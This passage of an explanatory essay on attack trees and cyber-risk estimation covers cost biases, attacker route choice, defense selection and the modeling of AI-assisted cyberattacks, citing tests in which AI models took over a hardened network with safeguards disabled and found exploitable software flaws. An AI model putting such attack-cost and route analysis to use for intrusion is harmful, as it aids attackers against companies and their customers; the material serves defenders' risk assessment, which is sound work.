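| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 for the larger phase |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 |

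In a note added to *SHA-1 Collision Found* (2017), Schneier called the 2012 estimate "pretty accurate". That is fair for 2017, but the accuracy was partly luck. One reader of the 2012 post objected that a SHA-1 operation takes about 2⁸ cycles, which would make Walker's cost 64 times too high. Another said that the server Amazon rented out at that price was about ten times weaker than the one Walker described, which would make the cost ten times too low. A reader of the 2017 post calculated that the actual collision had taken about 8.6 times as many operations as Walker assumed. If all three were right, the errors nearly cancel, since 64 divided by 10 and then by 8.6 is about 0.7.

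Schneier (2015), in *SHA-1 Freestart Collision*, gives three reasons why attacks get cheaper: computers get faster, which is generally predictable; people improve existing attacks, which is somewhat predictable; and people invent new attacks, which nobody can predict. Walker's estimate accounted only for faster computers. It still came within a factor of ten because he started from an attack already worked out in detail and looked less than ten years ahead. Rivest's estimate had to hold against every factoring method anyone might invent.

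A new method can also turn out worse than its inventors claim. Schneier (2009), in *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, reported an attack that needed only 2⁵² operations, and expected a collision within a year if the analysis was correct. The collision took almost eight years, and Walker's 2012 calculation started from an attack that needed 256 times as many operations. Published estimates of the work an attack requires can therefore rise as well as fall, even if attacks themselves always get better, as in the National Security Agency saying that Schneier likes to quote.

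The saying also applies only to a target that stays the same, as SHA-1 does. If a company changes its locks, the old estimate of what it costs to enter the office is too low.

### Why the cheapest route usually looks too cheap

Suppose a tree has five routes, each of which would cost the attacker $10,000. The analyst's estimate for each route is equally likely to be half the true cost or double it, and the errors are independent. The estimate at the root will still probably be too low, because an OR node takes the smallest value below it.

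The root shows $5,000 if at least one of the five estimates is too low. It shows $20,000 only if all five are too high, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. In the other 31 cases, the analyst reports a cheapest attack of $5,000, half the true figure. With n such routes, the chance of this is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ:

| Number of routes | Chance that the root shows $5,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 3 in 4 |
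| 5 | 31 in 32 |
| 10 | 1,023 in 1,024 |

The bias doesn't depend on the choice of half and double. If each estimate were equally likely to be $5,000 or $15,000, so that it was right on average, the root would still show $5,000 in 31 cases out of 32. In general, the average of the smallest of several estimates can't be higher than the smallest of their averages. Probabilities are biased upward, because the analyst picks the route that looks most likely to succeed, which will tend to be one whose chance of success somebody overestimated. Both biases make the system look less safe than it is.

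This bias depends on two conditions. First, the errors must be at least partly independent. If all five estimates depend on the same wrong guess about what a skilled burglar charges, they will all be too high or all too low, and the root is as likely to be double the true cost as half of it. Second, the routes must have similar costs. If one costs $10,000 and the other four cost $100,000, even a halved estimate for one of the four is $50,000, so the error at the root is just the analyst's error on the cheap route. The bias is therefore likely to be worst in a well-defended system, where the company has kept closing the cheapest route until several cost about the same.

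A missing branch can make the figure at the root too high, while noise tends to make it too low, but an analyst can't count on the two errors cancelling. In the example, noise can at most halve the figure, but a missing route could cost almost nothing. Looking for missing branches also increases the error from noise. If an analyst adds twenty routes and guesses a price for each, there is a good chance that one guess will be absurdly low and set the value of the root.

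The remedy is to estimate the cheapest route again before spending money on it. The second estimate should come from someone who hasn't seen the first, because a person who knows the first answer was $5,000 will probably say something close to it. In the example, a fresh estimate is again equally likely to be $5,000 or $20,000, so it no longer tends to come out low. The three or four cheapest routes are all worth estimating again, since the first round may have overestimated the cost of the one that is actually cheapest.

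### How fast estimates now expire

Walker expected the cost of an attack to halve every 18 months. For steps that an AI model can carry out, progress has recently been much faster. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

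These rates are estimates fitted to only a few models. Leaving out any one of the models behind the 4.7-month figure moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, which is still more than a fourfold increase in a year.

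AISI sets the same limit on how much text each model can process per task, so its trend in task length shows which steps a model can now do without an expert, but not what an attacker would pay. An analyst needs prices to estimate that, and several came out in 2026.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report what their company, Anthropic, spent searching widely used software for unknown flaws. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. An attacker who wants that particular flaw has to pay for the search, so the leaf value is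 closer to $20,000. An attacker who would accept any of the findings pays a few hundred dollars for each, though most will be less serious. In the backup example, the flaw could help an attacker stop the backup from running but wouldn't let them read the files.

Using a known flaw is cheaper than finding a new one. Anthropic spent less than $2,000 turning a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a way to take full control of a computer, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. This is the company's own figure, and it covers running the model but not the salaries of the people who set up the work and checked the results.

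AISI has published the cost of a complete break-in by AI models. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An analyst who had tested this step with the older model might have marked it "impossible", then soon had to change the entry to a few hundred dollars. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

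These prices are probably too low for a real company with a good security team. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network also ran without some of Windows's usual protections, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. The median cost is a better leaf value than the figure of about $50 that Engadget mentions, because that was for the fastest of twelve runs, and an attacker can't choose to have the fastest run.

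The price of a step can also fall sharply when a cheaper model becomes able to do it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares leading commercial models with ones that anyone can download. On tasks that both solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop. In another comparison, between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12. These results differ too much for an analyst to mark down old prices at a single rate. The comparisons also cover only tasks that the cheaper models could do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 on a longer simulated attack.

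Some attack steps may become more expensive, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Claude Mythos was released. Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) quotes the software developer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will. Disclosing a flaw can raise a leaf value in the attack tree of a company that installs updates promptly, because attackers have one less flaw to use, but it can lower the value for a company that doesn't, because attackers learn where to look and no longer have to pay for the search.

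After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

### Ranges, dates and triggers

Since leaf values are uncertain and go out of date, each one needs a range, a source, a date and a note of what would make it worth estimating again. For the backup example, with invented sources and ranges from half to double the original figures, the record might look like this:

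| Leaf | Range | Source and date | Estimate again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the passphrase | $25,000 to $100,000 | Computer rental prices, June 2026 | Someone publishes a faster way to guess |
| Bribe the administrator | $10,000 to $40,000 | Court records, 2019 to 2025 | A new administrator starts |
| Enter the office | $1,000 to $4,000 | Test, March 2026 | The company moves or changes the locks |
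| Take an unlocked laptop | $1,500 to $6,000 | Test, March 2026 | Laptops start locking themselves sooner |
| Trick the administrator out of a login | $500 to $2,000 | Test, May 2026 | An AI model does it in a published test |
| Pass the second login check | $4,000 to $16,000 | One expert's opinion, May 2026 | Someone publishes a way around the check |

To get a range for the root, the analyst calculates the tree once with all the low values and once with all the high ones. The laptop route costs between $2,500 and $10,000, and the login route between $4,500 and $18,000. The root's cost is therefore between $2,500 and $10,000.

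The cost ranges for the laptop and login routes also overlap, so the tree can't yet settle which defense to buy first. The single figures favored better locks because they made the laptop route clearly the cheapest. But if the laptop route costs $10,000 and the login route $4,500, better locks alone would achieve nothing, and the company should strengthen the login check first. Before choosing, it should pay for a test of that check, because the estimate rests on one person's opinion.

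The passphrase doesn't affect the root today, but it may later. If computing gets cheaper at the rate Walker assumed, guessing it will cost $12,500 in three years, about $5,000 in five and about $500 in ten. A gang can copy the encrypted backup now and wait. If the files have to stay secret for ten years, the company should use the ten-year figure, and even that will be too high if someone finds a better way to guess.

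A trigger has to be something that a particular person will notice, such as a change of locks, which the office manager will know about. "When the threat changes" is no use as a trigger. It also helps to write down how far a value would have to fall to change the root. With the original figures, a bribe would have to drop from $20,000 to below $5,000, so a report that bribes have become 10 percent cheaper needs no action.

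Leaves marked "impossible" are easy to forget, but they need dates and triggers too. For any step that consists of skilled computer work, the trigger should include a new AI model completing a similar task in a test. Such steps are worth checking every few months even if nothing seems to have happened, while the price of a bribe can probably wait for the annual review.

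## Allowing for an attacker who chooses the route

Suppose a company has listed 20 routes into its network and has a 0.95 chance of closing each one. If the routes are independent, the chance that it has closed all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one is open is therefore about 0.64, and an attacker who knows which one is open will use it.

### The advantage of choosing

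An accident that strikes one of the 20 routes at random gets through 5 percent of the time. An attacker who can see which routes are open gets through the same defenses 64 percent of the time. The gap widens as routes are added. With 50 routes, the attacker gets through 92 percent of the time, while the accident still gets through 5 percent of the time.

To be 95 percent sure of having closed all 20 routes, the company would need a 0.9974 chance of closing each one. That allows about one failure in 390 tries, instead of one in 20.

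These figures depend on the routes being independent. If all 20 stay closed as long as the company installs one software update correctly, which it does 95 percent of the time, the chance that all are closed is also 95 percent. Most companies are somewhere in between, because some of their defenses share a cause of failure and others don't.

The attacker's choice of route also limits what an analyst can learn from past attacks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's data on breaches, in which intruders abused login credentials in 22 percent of cases, exploited a software flaw in 20 percent and used phishing in 16 percent. The security firm Mandiant investigated a different set of incidents and found that 33 percent began with a software flaw. Such figures show which routes attackers preferred, given the defenses they met. If a company made phishing impossible,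 it couldn't count on avoiding 16 percent of its break-ins, because some of the phishers would try another route.

For the same reason, a route with no recorded attacks may be hard, or it may just take slightly more effort than phishing. An analyst should ask why nobody has used it. If attackers passed it over because other routes were easier, the company will lose that protection as it closes those routes.

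### When defenders strengthen one route

Schneier describes thieves who used chainsaws to cut through the walls of houses that had alarms only on the doors and windows. A homeowner who had studied past burglaries would probably have made the same mistake, since few burglars cut through walls. But this is a single anecdote, so it can't show how often or how quickly attackers switch routes.

British payment cards are a better-documented case. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes what happened when UK banks began checking a PIN instead of a signature. Fraud in shops declined, as the banks had expected. Thieves kept cloning British cards, but withdrew the money from cash machines abroad that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases where the seller never sees the card, such as those made online, rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving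 customers devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

The banks correctly predicted what would happen on the routes they were closing but misjudged how fast thieves would move to others. Böhme and Moore give the direction of these changes but no amounts, so their account doesn't settle whether total fraud rose or fell. A bank would need that total to decide whether the new cards were worth their price, since shop fraud could fall mostly because thieves had switched routes.

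Attackers may also switch to a route that is worse for the victim. In Schneier's safe example, they may threaten or hurt an owner who is paid too well to take a bribe.

Better defenses can also make new routes more attractive. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) derives this for mobile networks. Suppose a gang earns $100,000 from the known routes and could earn $400,000 from a new one. It gains by developing the new route if that costs less than $300,000. If the defender then cuts the earnings from the known routes to $20,000, developing the new route is worthwhile at any cost below $380,000. Less capable attackers give up because the known routes no longer pay.

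Someone who only counted attacks would see steady improvement, even as the most capable attacker gained more reason to look for a route missing from the tree. This result is theoretical and assumes that the defenses do nothing to make the new route harder or less profitable. It applies best to defenses that each block one known attack.

### What the attacker doesn't know

So far, the attacker has known which routes were open. A real one usually has to find out by trying, and each failed attempt may alert the defender. Suppose the attacker tries the 20 routes one after another, the company notices each failed attempt with a probability of 0.1, and the attack ends as soon as it notices. The attacker's chance of success falls from 0.64 to 0.33:

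| What the attacker can do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| See which routes are open | 0.64 |
| Try all 20, but stop when noticed | 0.33 |
| Try one route at random | 0.05 |

This is why the same system can be weak against a former employee who remembers which door doesn't lock, but fairly strong against a stranger.

A long route also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender independently notices each with probability 0.1, the attacker completes all ten unnoticed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Raising the chance of noticing each step to 0.2 reduces this to about 0.11. The attacker's chance of failing at least once grows with the number of steps to hide, just as the defender's grows with the number of routes to close.

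An attacker who chooses the route can weaken this advantage too. The calculation treats the ten chances of detection as independent, but one set of logs may record all ten steps. An intruder who starts by switching off the logging then risks detection only at that step. Attackers also tend to pick steps that are hard to notice, such as logging in with a real password, so the average chance of noticing a step is too high for the steps they will take. Noticing also helps only if someone responds before the attacker has finished.

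### Why most open routes go unused

If attackers always found the weakest point, far more people would be victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, tries to explain why more people aren't. In the version published as a book chapter, Florêncio and Herley (2013) cite a survey in which 90 percent of people shared passwords across accounts and about 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet they also cite estimates that fewer than 5 percent of users had an account hijacked in a year.

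Their explanation is that most online thieves attack a crowd without knowing who in it is vulnerable, so an attack has to pay on average, counting the failures. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with a bank account that holds $100 and has the dog's name as its password. They suppose that 1 percent of customers use such a password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent. Together, these conditions leave one vulnerable account per million customers. The thief earns $100 for a million attempts, and loses money if each attempt costs more than a hundredth of a cent. If 100 thieves have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each can expect $1.

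The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes they are independent. People who post about their dogs online may be more likely to use the dog's name as a password. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the attack would still yield very little.

A route can also go unused because an easier one offers the same kind of gain. Florêncio and Herley mention a technique that makes a shop's card terminal accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it while European shops accepted American cards that didn't require a PIN. This kind of safety is temporary, and in this case it would have ended once all cards required one.

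Even when some victims would be worth the effort, an attacker may be unable to pick them out. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, supposes that 1 person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and that the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley quotes figures by which a positive mammogram, after decades of research, is only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it. An attacker can insist on stronger signs, but will then miss most of the profitable targets.

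None of this protects someone an attacker has already singled out. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who know their victims, who want revenge or fame, or who pursue one target persistently. Such an attacker doesn't need an attack that works on average, so he picks the one with the best chance of success against this victim for the resources it takes. They agree that such a victim can't safely neglect any defense.

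An attack tree for one company's backup describes this second situation. Before using the tree, the company should consider whether anyone would single it out. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who have to spend effort on each victim need victims whose value is above average and visible from outside. A hospital or a bank fits that description better than a person with $100 in an account.

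That boundary moves when attackers need less effort per victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that attacks had to be broad because they were expensive to prepare, and crude because tailoring them to each victim took human work. It predicts that language models will loosen these limits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attackers concentrated on popular software because finding a flaw takes roughly the same effort however many people use a program. AI agents that find flaws with little effort could make less popular programs worth attacking too. A company that has relied on being too small or too unusual to attack should therefore reconsider the routes it left open for that reason.

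### Waiting for the first attack

Since many open routes go unused, a company that closes all of them in advance wastes money. Böhme and Moore built a model to find out when it is better to wait and see which one attackers use.

In the model, a company has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5 percent, and faces 25 possible attacks. It expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on, but the true costs may come in a different order. In each round, the company decides which attacks to defend against. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest undefended attack if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the company $25,000.

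Böhme and Moore compare a company that must buy all its defenses at the start with one that can add more after each attack. In the table, an uncertainty of 0 means the company knows every attack's cost exactly. The return is the company's gain from its defenses as a percentage of what it spends on them.

| Uncertainty | Can defenses be added later? | Defenses at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
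|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 0 | Yes | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | No | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| 1 | Yes | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | No | 0 | 100% | none |
| 4 | Yes | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | No | 0 | 100% | none |
| 8 | Yes | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When the company is slightly unsure, waiting lets it start with three fewer defenses. It suffers more attacks, but each one reveals which defense to buy next, so it wastes less money. When the company is very unsure and has only one chance to buy, it does best to buy nothing, and the attacker succeeds in every round. If it can buy more later, the early defenses become worth buying.

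A break-in therefore doesn't prove that a company was careless. But the result depends heavily on the size of the loss. At an uncertainty of 1, waiting adds attacks in 3.7 percent of rounds, which at $25,000 each costs an average of $925 per round. If each attack destroyed the whole asset, the same attacks would cost an average of $37,000 per round, out of the $50,000 the asset earns. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for a company that can survive an attack and learn from it.

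Waiting also requires the company to notice the attack and work out which route the attacker took. A gang that quietly copies an encrypted backup may leave nothing to learn from. Böhme and Moore add that if defenses need a large initial investment, a company with moderate uncertainty should buy more of them at the start than the table suggests. They also note that the model counts only the company's own losses, so waiting can be right for the company even when it is bad for the customers whose data it holds.

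### Choosing defenses

Before paying to close the cheapest route, a company should look at the second-cheapest, because the defense can raise the attacker's minimum cost by no more than the gap between them. In the backup example, better locks on the office could raise it by at most $4,000. The company should also ask what the second-cheapest route would do to the people involved, since a burglar who can't bribe the administrator may threaten him.

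A defense that many routes have to pass avoids much of this problem. It is the lower palisade, all the way around, that Schneier recommended instead of one enormous stake. Suppose the company in the backup example requires a second employee to approve any opening of the backup, and getting that approval would cost an attacker $15,000. The laptop route then costs $20,000, the login route $24,000 and the bribe $35,000. Guessing the passphrase still costs $50,000, because someone with a copy of the backup can do that without going through the company's software. The cost at the root rises from $5,000 to $20,000, slightly more than it would with both better locks and a stronger login check.

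For each shared defense, the company should look for branches missing from the tree by asking how someone could get around that defense. An attacker who buys the discarded drive for $500, for example, doesn't need anyone's approval. The company should also limit how often an attacker can try. If an attack has to get past three independent defenses, and each fails one time in ten, a single attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. But an attacker who can make a thousand attempts without consequences has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

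Detection can work even against routes nobody listed if it looks for something every attacker must eventually do. A thief can steal a bank password in dozens of ways, but still has to move the money. Florêncio and Herley suggest that catching fraudulent transfers may be a bank's best investment, because it protects all customers, even those with bad passwords, against all routes. For the backup, the equivalent would be an alert whenever someone copies an unusually large number of files, whatever account they use.

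A successful attack can be worthless to the attacker if the defender can undo it. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice, often an unwitting one, to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley notes that each accomplice can handle only one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of accomplices therefore limits this kind of theft, rather than the supply of stolen passwords.

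How much recovery helps depends on the attacker's goal. If a gang destroys the company's files, the company can restore them from an offline copy, which it should practice beforehand. But restoring files doesn't help if the gang wanted to read them, so the company also has to limit in advance what one break-in can expose, for example by encrypting each department's files with a different key and deleting files it no longer needs. It should also decide who can cut off a stolen laptop at night, because a thief may need only an hour to copy what is on it.

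## Modeling and testing AI-assisted cyberattacks

An AI system that can do one step of an attack doesn't necessarily make the whole attack more likely or more harmful. Analysts use the word uplift for what an attacker gains by using AI, whether in number of attempts, chance of success or damage. One of the first systematic attempts to estimate uplift came out in December 2025, from SaferAI, an organization that works on managing AI risks, and co-authors from universities and security companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack in six steps:

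1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each attack down into the steps it needs.
3. Estimate the damage if attackers had no useful AI (the baseline).
4. Choose tests of AI ability to link to each part of the estimate.
5. Ask experts how each part would change as AI did better on the tests.
6. Combine their answers in a simulation.

All nine models use the same formula:

**Damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

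### Nine scenarios with one route each

To choose the scenarios, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack. They favored combinations that had been common in the past, and removed those that seemed unrealistic, unlikely to benefit from AI or nearly identical to another. They graded attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 (an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend) to OC5 (the most capable states working on their top priorities).

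| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Trick a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account |
| OC2 | Buy stolen logins, copy a company's data and demand money |
| OC2 | Steal logins by phishing and sell them to other criminals |
| OC3 | Overload a financial company's systems so that they stop working |
| OC3 | Use ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| OC3 | Use ransomware against a large company |
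| OC4 | Cause a power cut by sabotaging a regional electric utility |
| OC4 | Do the same to a utility with millions of customers |
| OC5 | Steal designs from a maker of missiles and aircraft |

The steps of each attack come from the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. A tactic belongs in a model only if failing at it would ruin the attack, so each model is roughly one large AND node.

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees but decided against them. A tree describes a particular network, and no single network can represent thousands of different companies. There is also little data on specific networks, and experts would have had to estimate too many leaves.

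These are good reasons when the aim is to estimate damage across a whole economy. The drawback is that the model doesn't show the attacker's alternatives. If one way of spreading through a network fails, a real intruder may try another, and the expert has to account for this mentally when giving a single probability for the tactic. The method lets an analyst split a tactic into techniques joined by AND, OR or CHOICE. OR means that the attacker can try every technique, and CHOICE means that there is time for only one. In the ransomware model that is published in full, however, nearly every tactic has a single probability.

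### The ransomware model in numbers

The published model describes a group of about ten criminals with about $1 million who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a software flaw, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

To estimate how many such groups exist, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40 percent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of the groups that do so both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of that last set get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten, with a range from 1 to 40.

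They estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways and settled on 200. The group's working time would allow about 150, figures on past attacks suggested 350, and a guess at how many successes a group needs to stay motivated suggested 400.

The model includes 11 of the 14 tactics. Two are preparations, to which it assigns a 100 percent chance of success, because a group that fails to prepare never makes an attempt. The other nine have these baseline values:

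| Tactic | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious programs | 50% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% |
| Find the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Keep control of the programs from outside | 90% |
| Get the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |

The product is 0.064. No tactic fails more often than it works, yet about 94 percent of attempts fail.

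A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, on the assumption that 30 percent of victims pay $550,000 each. Murray and colleagues rounded the total to $0.8 million, which gives:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The sources and reasoning are public, so readers can check each leaf value. For instance, the $550,000 figure starts from a survey's average payment of $106,000. Murray and colleagues treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey.

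The estimate of the number of attempts has a less visible problem, because Murray and colleagues use "affiliate" in two ways. The ransomware operation LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. When Murray and colleagues estimate attempts from past attacks, they treat an affiliate as one person, so a group of ten would succeed 30 to 40 times a year. Elsewhere they define an affiliate as the whole group, which would then succeed only about three times a year. The model's own figures imply a baseline, without AI, of about 13 successes per group per year. That could be about three times too low or four times too high, depending on what an affiliate is.

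### From test scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues linked each uncertain part of the model to either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. For each of several tasks, experts imagined an AI system that could solve that task and every easier one, and estimated how much it would help the attacker.

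Some of these links are weak. The modelers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography, but they conceded that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Experts who discussed the model also found it hard to infer from hacking puzzles whether AI would be good at negotiating.

Murray and colleagues needed another approximation to convert a real system's score into "this task and every easier one". An agent based on OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks.

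Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for the small-company ransomware model alone. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

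The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. For each part of the model, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The computer fits a curve to each set of estimates. In each run, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves the effect of someone who gives high answers throughout. After 100,000 runs, the results form a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

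The table below shows the language model's most likely values for the ransomware model. The middle column represents the best scores Murray and colleagues had for October 2025, and the last column represents an AI system that has mastered both benchmarks.

| Part of the model | Baseline | AI in October 2025 | Benchmarks mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
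| Get into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious programs | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |

They didn't ask for new estimates of the four tactics that already had a baseline of at least 85 percent. With those unchanged, the chance of a successful attack rises from 6.4 percent to 10.4 percent with the AI of October 2025 and to 13.2 percent with the stronger system. The October 2025 AI adds no more than about 11 points to any one tactic, but together the gains make success over 60 percent more likely. Multiplying by the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack gives about $250 million in damage a year for the AI of October 2025 and about $550 million for the stronger system.

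These two totals are simple multiplications, made for comparison with the baseline of $102 million. The simulation's most likely total for October 2025 is $103 million, with a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Its closeness to the baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the simulation estimates the most likely value of the product, and these can differ greatly when the uncertainty is skewed.

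### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and higher still with AI that mastered both benchmarks. The largest increase from the October 2025 AI was for invoice fraud by amateurs, because the language model rated AI as already able to write personalized e-mails and research their recipients.

AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the formula's four terms accounted for most of the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues included two pairs of scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the power-grid pair, attackers did shift toward the large utility, though successful attacks on it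 grew by less than those on the small one.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This effect is unlikely to last, since attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign (recounted in Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*).

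Part of the decrease comes from the statistics. Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the most likely value stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, so that its average is 13.5. If the language model keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range from 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The same proportional drop in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage would lower the estimated risk by about 60 percent, even if none of the most likely values changed.

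They could compare the language model with people only on the small-company ransomware model. The two gave similar probabilities, within 6 percent of each other on average. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70 percent, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's. If the same holds for the other eight scenarios, the figures for those scenarios are too low. But the human answers aren't a reliable standard. One expert estimated that AI would cut a value to a third of its baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

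Other assumptions raise the figures. The models give attackers unrestricted access to the AI system, with no safeguards, and leave out any improvement in defenses. It isn't clear whether these errors are larger than the ones that lower the figures.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities. Setting priorities also requires care, because narrowing the ranges lowers risk most in the scenarios with the most lopsided baselines, which can change the ranking of scenarios as well as their totals.

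The column for October 2025 is also out of date. It combines a Cybench score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a BountyBench result from o3 that was already old because nobody had updated the public ranking. The language model's rationale for the large utility was that AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. Within months, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to take full control of a Linux computer. Anyone using the models today should look up current scores on both benchmarks first. Murray and colleagues chose these benchmarks partly because no system had come close to solving them completely. Once a system solves them completely, the models have no higher setting, so further AI progress can't change their results.

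### When steps depend on one another

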